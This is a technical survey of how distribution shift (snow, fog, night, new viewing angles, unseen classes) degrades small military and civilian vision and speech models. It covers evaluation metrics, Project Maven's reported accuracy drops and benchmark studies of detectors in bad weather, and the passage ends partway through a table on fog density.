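# Battlefield distribution shift in small vision, speech and language models

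## What distribution shift is and how its damage is measured

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data it processes in use. It is a common reason why models that do well in development do worse in the field. Military models are especially prone to it because labelled images and recordings of combat are scarce, so developers train largely on material from civilian settings or from exercises in good weather. The opponent also has good reason to disguise its vehicles.

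Many of the models that armies want at the front are edge models, meaning models small enough to run on a device such as a drone or radio without a link to a data centre. They keep working when jamming cuts the link, but they must run within the limits of the device's battery and processor. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) points out that a drone's limited computing power constrains both the model and any software that monitors it.

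Developers usually split their labelled data at random, train the model on the larger part and score it on the rest, the held-out test data. That score estimates how the model will do on more data from the same source, so it predicts field performance only if the field data resemble the test data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a survey of methods for noticing unfamiliar inputs, uses the term "closed-world assumption" for the assumption that training, testing and run-time data all come from one distribution.

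Almansour and Tonguz show that held-out scores can be a poor guide to accuracy on data from another source. They trained three image classifiers on one public collection of aerial scenes and tested them on held-out images from it, then on a second collection, using only the categories that both share. The three scored 98.21%, 98.42% and 98.84% on the held-out images, and 84.37%, 88.16% and 91.47% on the second collection. The gap between the highest and lowest scores grew from 0.63 to 7.10 points, and a buyer who compared only the held-out scores would have had no strong reason to prefer any of the three. The two collections differ in geography and in how the images were acquired, so the experiment cannot isolate one cause of the loss. The scenes are also civilian, so the size of the loss is weak evidence of how much accuracy would fall in combat.

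### Four kinds of shift

Here, x is an input, such as an image, and y is the right answer for it, while p denotes probabilities in the training data and q denotes probabilities in the field. The joint probability p(x, y) equals p(x) p(y | x), which is how common an input is times how likely each answer is for that input. It also equals p(y) p(x | y), which is how common a class is times how likely the input is within that class. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) defines the main kinds of shift by which of these factors differs between p and q.

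In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the correct label for a given input does not: q(x) ≠ p(x), while q(y | x) = p(y | x). For example, a tank under snow is still a tank, even if images of white ground and half-covered hulls were rare or absent in training. The shift causes errors because a trained model only approximates p(y | x), and the approximation may be badly wrong for images unlike those it was trained on.

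Concept shift is the reverse, with q(y | x) ≠ p(y | x) and, in the pure case, no change in p(x). Suppose an inflatable decoy produces the same image as a real tank. Before the enemy fielded decoys, the right answer for that image was "tank", and now it is sometimes "decoy". *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks concept shift as the hardest kind, because no method can withstand arbitrary changes in the link between input and answer. Whether a decoy causes concept shift depends on the sensor. If a thermal camera picks up the missing engine heat, the decoy gives a different input from the tank, and a model can in principle learn to separate them.

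Label shift changes how common the classes are but not how each class looks, so q(y) ≠ p(y) while q(x | y) = p(x | y). This can make most of a classifier's flags wrong even if its error rates stay the same. A hypothetical classifier flags 90% of military trucks and wrongly flags 5% of civilian ones. If half of 1,000 trucks are military, it raises 475 flags, of which 450, or 95%, are right. On a road where only 20 trucks in 1,000 are military, it flags 18 of those and 49 of the 980 civilian trucks, so only 27% of its flags are right. Label shift is easy to correct for if those two rates hold. The classifier flagged 6.7% of the traffic, and (6.7 − 5) / (90 − 5) gives the true military share of 2%. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) notes that estimating class shares is generally harder under covariate or concept shift, and often takes extra assumptions or knowledge of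 the domain.

An unseen class is a kind of object for which the model had no training examples, such as a vehicle that enters service after training. For that class, p(y) = 0 and q(y) > 0. Hodge and colleagues illustrate label shift with the arrival of a new class, and an unseen class is formally an extreme case of label shift. But it needs a different remedy, because correcting for class proportions doesn't help a model that has no label for the object. An ordinary classifier has to choose one of the labels it has.

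Shaya (2026) tested a similar situation with radar in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, training a network on 40 civilian vehicle types seen from a shallow angle (15° of depression), and on 30 of them also from a steep one (60°). At the steep angle, the network recognised the 30 types 68.6% of the time and the other ten 9.0% of the time. It labelled 89.5% of the steep-angle images of those ten as one of the 30. When no type had steep-angle training images, accuracy was 22.4%, so adding them for only some types made recognition of the others worse. To an operator, the system would look competent at that angle while misidentifying the types left out. As a simple safeguard, Shaya suggests using the viewing angle, which the system always has, to pass an image to an analyst when the nearest reference images were taken from too different an angle.

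### Shortcut learning

Covariate shift does some of its worst damage when a model relies on shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines these as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. If nearly all the cows in a training set stand on grass, grass is a good predictor of "cow", and a model that relies on it fails to recognize a cow on a beach. In another example, a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

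Random held-out tests cannot reveal this, because the grass and the token are in the test images too. Geirhos and colleagues argue that a larger dataset does not reliably fix it either, because systematic links between objects and backgrounds persist at scale. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) reports that when several cues in a training set predicted the class equally well, networks tended to rely on simple ones such as colour.

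The best-documented military case is MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles that has been the main benchmark for radar target recognition for over 25 years. Shaya trained a modern network on it that reached 99.1% accuracy. Shaya then blanked out the central 96 × 96 pixels of each 128 × 128 training and test image, which left a thin frame of ground and no vehicle. Accuracy was still 73.3%, compared with 10% for guessing. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) traces the link between ground and vehicle class to the texture of the ground and the strength of its echo relative to the vehicle's.

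The 73.3% proves that the surroundings contain information about the class, but not that a network trained on whole images uses it. Shaya cites an older experiment by Belloni and colleagues that offers evidence of this. Removing the surroundings lowered an already trained classifier's accuracy from 98% to 33%, almost as low as removing the vehicle did (27%). Some of that drop may be due to how unusual a blanked image is.

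Shaya's tests on the 40 civilian vehicle types show more clearly what happens when the ground changes. A network trained on sandstone and bare soil scored 96.8% on held-out images from those scenes, but 22.8% on images from a factory, a town and woodland. Cropping the images to a square around the vehicle, again in both training and testing, raised the score on the new scenes to 30.8%, so the background there had been misleading the network. The cropped score was still far below the 94.7% on familiar scenes. The background shortcut therefore explains part of the loss but probably not most of it, although the square was wider than the typical vehicle and let some ground in. Pretraining on about 180,000 radar images did not remove the shortcut either, as a network pretrained this way scored even higher on the empty MSTAR frames, at 79.2%.

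### Shift and lost information

Some conditions hurt a model because they look unfamiliar, and others because they remove the information it needs. Light fog lowers contrast but may leave every outline visible. Thick smoke can block all visible light, so that a tank and an empty field produce the same grey frame. In the notation above, p(y | x) for that frame is the overall share of scenes that contain a tank. Even the best possible model can only guess the more common answer, and training cannot improve on that guess.

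Retraining the model on the condition and testing it again can tell the two apart. If the score recovers, the information was still in the input. He, Ding and colleagues (2023) review earlier work of this sort in *On the Robustness of Object Detection Models on Aerial Images*. Fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) on blurred images improved performance on images with the same blur. Networks trained on one type of image damage could beat human vision on that type, but they generalised poorly to other types.

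Retraining shows the minimum loss caused by unfamiliar conditions, but it doesn't explain the remaining loss. Suppose a detector scores 80 in clear air, 50 in fog, and 70 in fog after retraining on foggy images. At least 20 of the 30 lost points came from unfamiliarity with fog. The other 10 may reflect information lost in the fog, too few foggy training images, or a model too small to handle both conditions, which is plausible for an edge model. The foggy test images should come from different places than the foggy training images, because otherwise the model may have recovered its score by learning a new shortcut.

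### Scoring detectors and speech recognisers

A detector is a model that draws a box around each object in an image and names its class. Its standard score is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100. According to *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023), the calculation begins with intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the predicted box and the true one divided by the total area they cover together. A box usually counts as correct if it has the right class and an IoU of at least 0.5.

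Small objects miss the 0.5 threshold more easily than large ones. A sideways error of 4 pixels gives a 100 × 50 pixel box an IoU of 4,800 / 5,200, or 0.92, but gives a 10 × 5 pixel box only 30 / 70, or 0.43, which counts as a miss. *Training Deep Learning Models with Hybrid Datasets for Robust Automatic Target Detection* (2024) also reports results at 0.25 because boxes around small radar targets looked right to the eye but failed at 0.5. Distant vehicles in drone video are similarly small.

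Next come precision, the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall, the share of real objects found. Say a set of images contains four trucks and the detector draws five boxes labelled "truck". In order of falling confidence they are right, right, wrong, right, wrong. Going down the list:

| Boxes counted | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
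| 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, using at each recall level the highest precision reached at that level or any higher one. The first two trucks each contribute 0.25 × 1.00, the third contributes 0.25 × 0.75, and the truck the detector missed contributes nothing. The total is 0.69, or 69 out of 100. If the average precision for tanks is 50, the mAP over both classes is about 59. Benchmarks differ in how finely they sample the curve. More importantly, some use only the 0.5 threshold, while others follow the COCO dataset and average over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. The second method requires tighter boxes and gives lower scores, so the two kinds of mAP are not comparable.

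For speech the usual measure is word error rate (WER). One aligns the model's transcript with what the speaker actually said, using as few corrections as possible, and counts:

WER = 100 × (S + D + I) / N

Here S is the number of substituted words, D the number of deleted words, I the number of inserted words and N the number of words spoken. If the radio message "two trucks moving north on route six" is transcribed as "two tracks moving on route sixty six", there is one substitution (tracks), one deletion (north) and one insertion (sixty) over seven spoken words, so the WER is 43%. A lower WER is better. Insertions can push it past 100%, so a two-word reply transcribed as five wrong words has a WER of 250%.

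Word error rate (WER) weights every word equally, so losing "north" counts the same as losing "on", though only the first error could send a patrol the wrong way. The textbook chapter *Automatic Speech Recognition* reports that researchers generally want a measure that gives content words more weight, but have struggled to agree on one that suits every application.

### Absolute and relative drop

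The absolute drop is the number of points a model loses under shift. The relative drop is the share of its clean-data score that it loses: (clean score − shifted score) / clean score. The two measures can rank models in opposite order, as two invented detectors show.

| | mAP in clear weather | mAP in snow | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 60 | 42 | 18 points | 30% |
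| Detector B | 30 | 18 | 12 points | 40% |

B loses fewer points, partly because it had fewer to lose, but A loses a smaller share of its starting score. The two measures give the same ranking when the starting scores are close. In Almansour and Tonguz's experiment, for example, the weakest classifier lost 13.8 points, or 14%, and the strongest lost 7.4 points, or 7%. The measures diverge when one model starts far below the other, as a small model usually does when compared with a large one.

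*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) introduced a version of the relative measure for detectors, the score on corrupted images divided by the score on clean ones. Subtracting this ratio from 1 gives the relative drop. A study by He and colleagues applies the measure to aerial images with 19 kinds of artificial damage at five strengths each. They warn that a model with a high average score on damaged images is not necessarily robust, since its performance may still fall faster than a weaker model's. A detector can also be very robust and nearly useless, as when its score goes from 20 to 19, so anyone choosing between A and B for a winter campaign should look at their absolute scores, 42 and 18.

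When distribution shift harms a speech model, its word error rate rises. An increase from 5% to 10% is five more errors per hundred words, but it is also a doubling of errors, so it matters whether a paper reports the absolute or the relative increase.

### Noticing a shift without labels

All these scores need the right answers, which someone has to supply afterwards, so a drone cannot compute them in flight. Out-of-distribution detection tries to flag inputs that differ from the training data without needing those answers, so that the system can alert an operator or fall back on something safer. Hodge and colleagues divide the methods into filters, which use the model's own features or outputs, and wrappers, which put a second algorithm around the model. A simple filter flags an input when the model's confidence in its top answer is low. Filters are efficient, but their performance depends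 on that of the model they check. Wrappers are more independent of the model but need extra computation.

The survey describes several limits of detection. A detector that is right 99% of the time may still be unsafe, since the remaining 1% can be enough to cause a serious accident. An unfamiliar input is not necessarily dangerous. The hardest inputs to catch look like the training data but mean something else, and a good decoy is an example. Very few papers report how long their methods take to run.

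Almansour and Tonguz found that checking a model's confidence took about 0.25 milliseconds per image on a data-centre graphics card, rather than on drone hardware. The check separated familiar from shifted images only moderately well. It scored 0.72 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and had a false-positive rate of 83% at a true-positive rate of 95%. Statistical tests on batches of 16 to 64 images generally did better, but a drone on its final approach may not have time to collect a batch.

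### How developers shrink models

Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits. Marie and Fujita (2025), in *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation*, give the standard scheme. With N bits per weight, the step size is s = max|w| / (2^(N−1) − 1), each weight w is stored as the whole number round(w / s), and the model computes with s times that number. If the largest absolute weight in a group is 0.70, the step at 4 bits is 0.70 / 7 = 0.10, so a weight of 0.34 is stored as round(3.4) = 3 and the model uses 0.30. At 8 bits it would use 0.342. At 2 bits the only available values are −0.70, 0 and 0.70, so it would use 0. One unusually large weight makes the step larger for every weight that shares it, so developers often give each small group of weights, 128 for example, its own step size. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory for the weights to roughly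 a quarter.

Pruning removes weights or whole parts of a model, typically those that contribute least to its output. Removing individual weights leaves a network full of zeros, which runs faster only on hardware and software that can skip them. Removing whole channels or layers makes the network smaller on any device. Developers usually train the model a little more afterwards to recover accuracy. Studies that Marie and Fujita review found that compression tends to harm rare features and languages the most.

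Distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one. The large model might give an image 70% "truck", 25% "armoured carrier" and 5% "car", and the small model learns to reproduce those proportions, which carry more information than the single label "truck". The small model is trained to match the large one only on the images used for distillation, so if none of them show snow, it doesn't learn directly how the large model handles snow.

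## Project Maven and tank recognition in snow

Project Maven is the US military's best-known programme for finding targets with AI. The Pentagon launched it in April 2017 to pick out objects in drone video, because its drones filmed far more than analysts could watch. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reviews a history of the project by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. Maven's developers began training models on satellite photographs in 2020, and from 2022 their software helped Ukraine find Russian targets. The name covers both the computer-vision models that label objects in images and the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir that puts those labels on a map with other intelligence. The well-known accuracy figures are for the vision models.

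Bloomberg reported Project Maven's tank-recognition figures in 2024, though most people know them second-hand. *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* (York, 2024), in the Kyiv Independent, reports that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time. Maven's software did so about 60% of the time, and 30% in snow, a drop of about 30 percentage points, or half.

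Other outlets give the same numbers with different details. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* refers to "objects" where York refers to a tank, and identifies the people as analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps, the army unit that tested Maven in live-fire exercises. In 2026 Air Force Times wrote that accuracy drops below 30% in "adverse conditions, such as bad weather or poor visibility", which is a much broader claim than York's. Snow on the ground under a clear sky doesn't reduce visibility, and a model that fails in those conditions may or may not fail in fog.

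### What the figures leave open

None of these three accounts gives the number of images. This matters most for the snow figure, since there were probably fewer snowy images. A score of 30% on 20 images is compatible with a true rate of about 15% to 52%. On 500 images, the range would be about 26% to 34%.

The task is unclear too. "Correctly identify a tank" could mean finding the tanks in an image (recall), being right when the software labels a box "tank" (precision), or naming a vehicle that someone has already pointed out. Kraus writes that more than half of Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong, which puts precision there below 50%. The later 60% is not clearly an improvement on that, because it may not measure precision.

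Accuracy on video is also ambiguous, because a model may label an object in only some of the frames that show it. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the early models assessed each frame separately, so their labels flickered on and off and distracted the operators. If a tank is in view for 100 frames and the model labels it in 60, the score per frame is 60%, even though the operator has seen the tank.

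York mentions only "various types of imaging data". Maven takes in ordinary photographs, infrared and radar, and snow changes each of them differently. If the snowy images came from a different mix of sensors than the rest, part of the 30-point fall may be due to the sensors rather than the snow.

These accounts give no snow figure to compare with the soldiers' 84%, so nobody can tell from them whether people also did worse in snow. Comparing soldiers with software is shaky even in ordinary conditions. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team struggled to test its algorithms partly because it had no human baseline. The team also considered the comparison unfair, since software can search areas too vast for any human and pass what it finds to a person for checking. A soldier who studies a few images at leisure is doing a different job, and it is unclear from the accounts how long the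 soldiers had.

### Desert training or hidden tanks

The usual explanation for the poor snow score is that Maven's training data came mostly from deserts. The project began with footage from places where US drones were already flying, such as Somalia, Iraq and Afghanistan. Manson told The Wire China that algorithms that had become good enough in the desert "couldn't recognize anything" in the Philippines, where the background was largely green and the objects were different. The algorithms' accuracy fell to 30% or lower. In Ukraine they could not recognise tanks, tell when a tank had lost its turret, or recognise objects in snow.

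Alternatively, snow may hide tanks from any observer. Snow on the hull and barrel breaks up the outline, and an image taken from high above may not contain enough other detail to recognize the tank. But snow can also make a tank easier to find, because a dark hull stands out against white ground and the tank's tracks lead to it.

The score fell just as low in the Philippines without any snow, which is good evidence that unfamiliar surroundings and objects can lower it this much. It doesn't prove that they did so in Ukraine.

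Retraining provided more direct evidence. The Americans collected more satellite images, including pictures of the Russian tanks lined up on the route to Kyiv, and had their vendors retrain the algorithms on them. Detection scores that had fallen to between 10% and 30% "started to come back up", in Manson's words. The images must therefore have contained the information needed for whatever performance the models regained.

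But Manson gave The Wire China no final score, and other conditions also changed during those months. Kraus dates the frequent sharing of Maven-aided target locations with Ukraine to May 2022, when the snow had melted. Tanks lined up on a road are also easier to find than tanks scattered in a wood. If the vendors tested the new models on the same column they had trained them on, the models may have partly learned to recognize that stretch of road.

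In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes the AI of early 2022 as not adapted "to Ukraine or to snow or to tanks". The snow-covered ground was a covariate shift. Tanks must have been rare in footage of insurgents, so for some models they may have been close to an unseen class. Destroyed tanks are an unseen class for any model that has to distinguish wrecks from working vehicles but was trained without examples of wrecks.

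The date of the snow figure therefore matters. If the 60% and the 30% come from the same models at the same time, any unfamiliarity with tanks lowered both, and the gap is due to snow or something that came with it. If the 30% dates from early 2022 and the 60% from after the retraining, the gap also reflects everything else the models learned in between. It is unclear from York's account which is the case.

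A fair test would photograph the same vehicles at the same sites with the same sensor, before and after snowfall. Soldiers would label the images under a fixed time limit. So would the original software and a copy retrained on snowy images from other places. The published figures fill only half of the table:

| | Bare ground | Snow |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 84% | not reported |
| Original software | about 60% | about 30% |
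| Software retrained on snow | not reported | not reported |

(York does not say that the 84% and 60% come from bare ground only, so even those two cells are a guess.)

If the soldiers scored 80% in snow, the tanks would be visible in most of the images, and the fault would lie with the software. If they scored 42%, snow would have reduced their score by the same proportion as the software's, and hidden tanks could explain the whole drop. Even that result would not be conclusive, because soldiers who had spent their careers looking at deserts might also be out of practice with snow. Testing the retrained software would help to decide. If its score rose back to nearly 60% on the snowy images, those images must have contained the information it needed. Researchers have measured how much worse detectors perform in snow on public, mostly civilian images, but the Maven case still lacks soldiers'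 scores on snowy images.

### A missile recogniser and a new viewing angle

A US Air Force case from 2021 includes the software's estimate of its own accuracy, but no human comparison. In Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described an experimental target recogniser that had done well when one sensor viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. Testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said that the software was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" and that its confidence was 90%.

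A change in viewpoint is a form of covariate shift. A side view of a missile on its launcher shows the wheels, the length of the tube and the gap underneath, but from above the missile looks like a long, thin rectangle, perhaps with a shadow. The correct label is "missile" in both views, but the pixels have little in common, so a model trained only on side views has had no chance to learn that the rectangle is a missile. Military training sets are prone to this gap because, as Defense One explains, armed forces may have many images of one type, such as overhead pictures, and very few of any other. They also can't photograph an opponent's missiles from every side the way a car company can photograph pedestrians.

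Simpson's example does not isolate the effect of the angle, because the sensor and the number of missiles also changed. Defense One gives no score for the original conditions, so the drop cannot be calculated. Shaya's radar experiment is better evidence on the effect of angle because it kept the vehicle types the same at both angles.

The Air Force case shows that a model's confidence can be misleading. If a model's confidence is well calibrated, labels with 90% confidence are right nine times in ten. An operator who received 100 such labels from this recogniser would expect about 10 errors but get about 75. Sending every label below 80% confidence to an analyst would have caught none of these errors, assuming the model's confidence stayed close to 90%. Simpson called the program "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

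This case has also changed in the retelling. Air Force Times reports the 25% figure as a result "in real conditions", while Defense One describes a test of an experimental program. Neither gives the number of images involved.

### Accuracy since 2024

The Maven figures describe software from 2024 or earlier, so they should not be used to estimate what the system can do now. Air Force Times still reported the 60% and 84% figures in the present tense in 2026. No comparable figure from 2025 or 2026 appears to be public.

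Officials have said more about Maven's use and speed than about its accuracy. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) took over Maven's imagery work in January 2023. In May 2025, its director reported 20,000 active users and an 80% improvement in the time the models take to process data (Whitworth, 2025, *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*). The agency had also accredited two AI models, one of them for Maven, but Whitworth described the standards only in general terms, such as reliability and legal and ethical compliance. A further accreditation campaign for vision models was due to run until 21 July 2026, according to SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026). NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* credits Maven with "high accuracy" in telling an object from a non-object, which is easier than telling a tank from a truck.

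The military has collected many images of Chinese ships since 2023, and its developers have shown the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff a model that can recognise a Chinese destroyer. But Manson told The Wire China in 2026 that accuracy "is not where anyone would want it to be".

Outsiders have little chance of checking claims about Maven. Kraus notes that the project has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years and that its budget is classified. Outsiders can't use the results of strikes either, because the number of US strikes in Iraq and Syria that Maven's algorithms aided is also secret, as Shabibi (2026) points out in *Maven's dawn*.

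### A large system and its edge versions

Maven is a large networked system. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites Manson's finding that the US command for the Middle East fed it from 179 data sources in 2024. Its failure in snow is therefore evidence about distribution shift, but it doesn't show whether small models are affected more. Finding that out would require testing a large and a small model on the same snowy images.

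The military has tried to move Maven's algorithms onto drones. Manson told Bateman that the effort partly "fell flat" because the algorithms arrived late, were hard to fit to many kinds of drone, and met resistance from companies that preferred their own. A drone also has fewer ways to make up for a bad image. A drop of ocean spray can interrupt a single-camera drone boat's tracking of a ship, though the risk is lower for a boat with several lenses.

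Retraining is also harder at the edge. In 2022, the Americans could call Microsoft and Amazon and ask for a better algorithm overnight, but a drone cut off by jamming has to use the model it took off with. Whitworth described a system called GAMBLER that lets troops create new image-recognition models in the field within hours or days instead of months. Manson considers it "mission-critical" to have algorithms that already suit the terrain and the enemy's weapons in the opening days of a war, and the Americans did not have them in Ukraine.

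## Detectors trained in clear daylight and tested in fog, rain, snow, smoke and darkness

Public driving datasets allow the kind of test that is missing for Maven. Researchers can train several detectors on the same clear-weather images, test them all on the same bad-weather images and report how many objects of each class the test contained. But these datasets are less realistic as a test of battlefield detection, because most vehicles in them are cars on a road a short distance ahead of the camera, often with their lights on.

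### Five detectors on Swiss roads

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), Mahin, Das and colleagues trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, a collection of American dashcam footage. They then tested the detectors, without further training, on ACDC, a collection of Swiss driving images in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The task was to find cars, buses, trucks and people. Three of the detectors belong to the YOLO family, which locates and names objects in a single pass and so suits small devices. The other two are Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies them, and DETR, which is built on a transformer, the type of network behind large language models.

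The first column below gives each detector's mAP on clear BDD100K images, at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The other columns give the relative drop on ACDC.

| Detector | Clear mAP | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 60 | 0% | 29% | 24% | 58% |
| YOLOv8m | 67 | 0% | 25% | 23% | 53% |
| YOLO11m | 68 | 0% | 24% | 24% | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN | 56 | 0% | 19% | 16% | 50% |
| DETR | 28 | 3% | 35% | 24% | 63% |

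Darkness hurt detection by far the most. The snow losses are at most about half as large as Maven's, and fog seems to have caused almost no loss.

Results also differed greatly by class. This table gives the smallest and largest drop among the five detectors:

| Class | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | Objects in night images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0–11% | 6–15% | 0–0.5% | 22–34% | 2,000 |
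| Person | 9–13% | 21–27% | 1–11% | 35–49% | 829 |
| Bus | 0% | 51–68% | 45–66% | 77–88% | 57 |
| Truck | 0–12% | 2–39% | 24–40% | 73–91% | 22 |

Cars held up much better than trucks and buses in bad conditions. Mahin and colleagues suggest that this is because large objects keep more of their visible structure, but trucks and buses are larger than cars. A likelier explanation is that the training data contained 139,549 cars but only 7,424 trucks and 2,732 buses, so the detector had far fewer chances to learn what trucks and buses look like when part of them is dark or wet. If that is right, it is a problem for military models, whose most important classes are often the rarest in the training data.

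### Problems with the comparison

The night result depends heavily on just 79 buses and trucks. They make up under 3% of the objects, but this mAP weights the four classes equally, so they determine half of the night score. They account for 73% of the points lost at night by YOLO11m, the best of the five detectors in clear weather. Its drop would be 27% instead of 54% if the score were averaged over cars and people alone.

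The truck result is the least certain. At night, each of the three YOLO models found 5 of 22 trucks, a recall of 23%, which is compatible with a true rate of about 10% to 43%. Their recall on trucks in clear weather was 50% to 59%, so trucks were almost certainly harder to find in the night images. But the sample is too small to distinguish a detector that lost 73% from one that lost 91%.

The trucks, cameras and streets also changed along with the light. American trucks often have long bonnets, while European ones usually have flat fronts. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021), who introduced the Swiss dataset in *ACDC*, kept only the stretches of video where the bad conditions were intense. They mounted the camera behind the windscreen in fog, rain and snow, and in front of it at night, so some of the loss in rain may come from water on the glass. Mahin and colleagues list 1,661 rain images,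 but ACDC has only 1,000 with labels, so the origin of the rest is unclear.

The fog column shows that the change of country affected the scores. Mahin and colleagues record any improvement as a drop of zero, but their class scores imply that Faster R-CNN rose from 56 in clear weather to 60 in fog. Fog is unlikely to have helped it. The Swiss fog images were probably easier for another reason, such as emptier roads, since they contain about 4 cars each, compared with about 11 in the clear test images. This could hide a real drop caused by fog.

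ACDC can be used to separate the effect of weather from that of place, because it pairs each bad-weather image with one of the same scene in clear daylight. The drop in accuracy from BDD100K's clear American images to ACDC's clear Swiss ones would measure the effect of place, and the further drop on ACDC's bad-weather images would measure the effect of weather. Mahin and colleagues instead compare every condition with clear BDD100K images.

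DETR's results deserve less weight than the others. It scored only 28 in clear weather, perhaps because the learning rate and 100 passes through the training data that the researchers used for all five detectors suited it badly. The other four detectors' scores dropped by 19% to 29% in rain and by 50% to 58% at night. The researchers used a single random seed, so small differences between these four may be due to chance.

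Mahin and colleagues also grouped detections by confidence and averaged the gap between each group's confidence and the share of its detections that were correct. For the YOLO models this gap stayed below 0.03 in every condition, while DETR's grew from 0.44 in clear weather to 0.58 at night. The YOLO result looks much better than that of the Air Force's "confidently wrong" missile recogniser, but the measure covers only the boxes that a detector draws. A missed truck has no confidence score, so an operator could trust every box and still not know about the other 17 trucks.

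### Night within one dataset

Tests within BDD100K avoid the change of country. *BDD100K* (2018), the paper that introduced the dataset, compares a detector trained on 30,000 daytime images with one trained on 30,000 images from other times of day. The scores are average precision:

| Training images | Tested by day | Tested at other times |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 30.6 | 23.6 |
| Other times | 25.9 | 25.3 |

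The day-trained detector lost 7.0 points, or 23%. That is less than half the smallest night loss on ACDC, where losses ranged from 50% to 63%, but close to the 27% that YOLO11m lost on cars and people. The comparison is rough because "other times" includes dawn and dusk and the two studies scored different sets of classes. Still, it suggests that much of the night loss on ACDC had causes other than darkness.

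Training on the dark images regained only 1.7 of the 7.0 points lost, so unfamiliarity explains at least that much. The rest may be due to harder scenes or to information missing from the dark images. More night images in training would probably help a colour-camera detector somewhat, but these figures give little reason to expect a full recovery.

Night is harder for some tasks than for others. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of naturally occurring shifts, used BDD100K to train models to identify which of nine kinds of object appear in an image. With both day and night images in training, the models did slightly better on the darker images than on a mixed set. Such a model needs to recognise only one nearby car to be right about cars, whereas a detector also has to find the distant, unlit ones.

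A developer may not notice that a model is weak at night if the training and test images were both filmed by day. Hashemi, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation*, used an image generator to turn daytime test images into night scenes. Adding these images made it easier to tell models that had trained on night images from models that had not. The method suits military buyers, who often cannot inspect a supplier's training data, but it needs some real night images to train the generator.

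### Small drones in synthetic fog

Fog looks far more harmful in studies of cameras that watch for small drones. Pouladi, Ahsani and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog*, added artificial fog to real images of drones in the sky. They used the standard equation for how fog changes the brightness of each pixel:

I = J × t + A × (1 − t), with t = exp(−β × d)

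J is the pixel's brightness in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog itself and d is the distance to the object the pixel shows. The share of light that gets through, t, shrinks with distance and with the density of the fog, β. The first term is the light from the object that still reaches the camera, and the second is daylight that the fog scatters into it.

When the sky is as bright as the fog, the difference in brightness between a drone and the sky is (J − A) × t. Suppose the drone would be 150 levels darker than the sky without fog, on a scale of 0 to 255. At the study's greatest distance and densest fog setting, t is 0.027, so the difference shrinks to about 4 levels.

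Pouladi and colleagues trained YOLO11 drone detectors of three sizes on clean images only, or on sets in which 30%, 50%, 70% or 100% of the images were foggy. The detectors trained only on clean images did worst in fog, and their scores fell steeply as it thickened. Recall fell much faster than precision, so the typical failure was a missed drone rather than a false alarm. Adding foggy images to the training set recovered much of the loss, and the increase from none to 30% made the biggest difference.

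The researchers also fed the detections into software that follows a drone from frame to frame. The tracking score is 1 for a perfect track and falls with every miss, false alarm or confusion of one object with another. On one video, the smallest detector, trained on clear images, scored 1.00 in clear air, 0.27 in medium fog and 0 in the densest fog. When half its training images were foggy, it scored 1.00, 0.99 and 0.57. Training on fog helped little on the hardest video, where the drone was difficult to track even in clear air. The two versions scored 0.25 and 0.26 in clear air, and 0 and 0.05 in the densest fog.

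Removing fog with image-restoration software before detection helped mainly the detectors trained on clear images. Those trained on foggy images gained little and sometimes did slightly worse. The software can leave halos and distorted edges, which matter when a drone covers only a few pixels, and it takes extra computing power.

A second study gives exact detection scores. Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, trained one detector on clear images and another on an equal mix of clear and foggy ones, then tested both at ten fog densities. These are some of their mAP scores, averaged over the ten IoU thresholds:

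| Fog density (β) | Trained on clear images | Trained on clear and foggy images |
|---|---|---|
| No fog | 56.7 | 51.5 |
| 0.05 | 37.3 | 49.6 |
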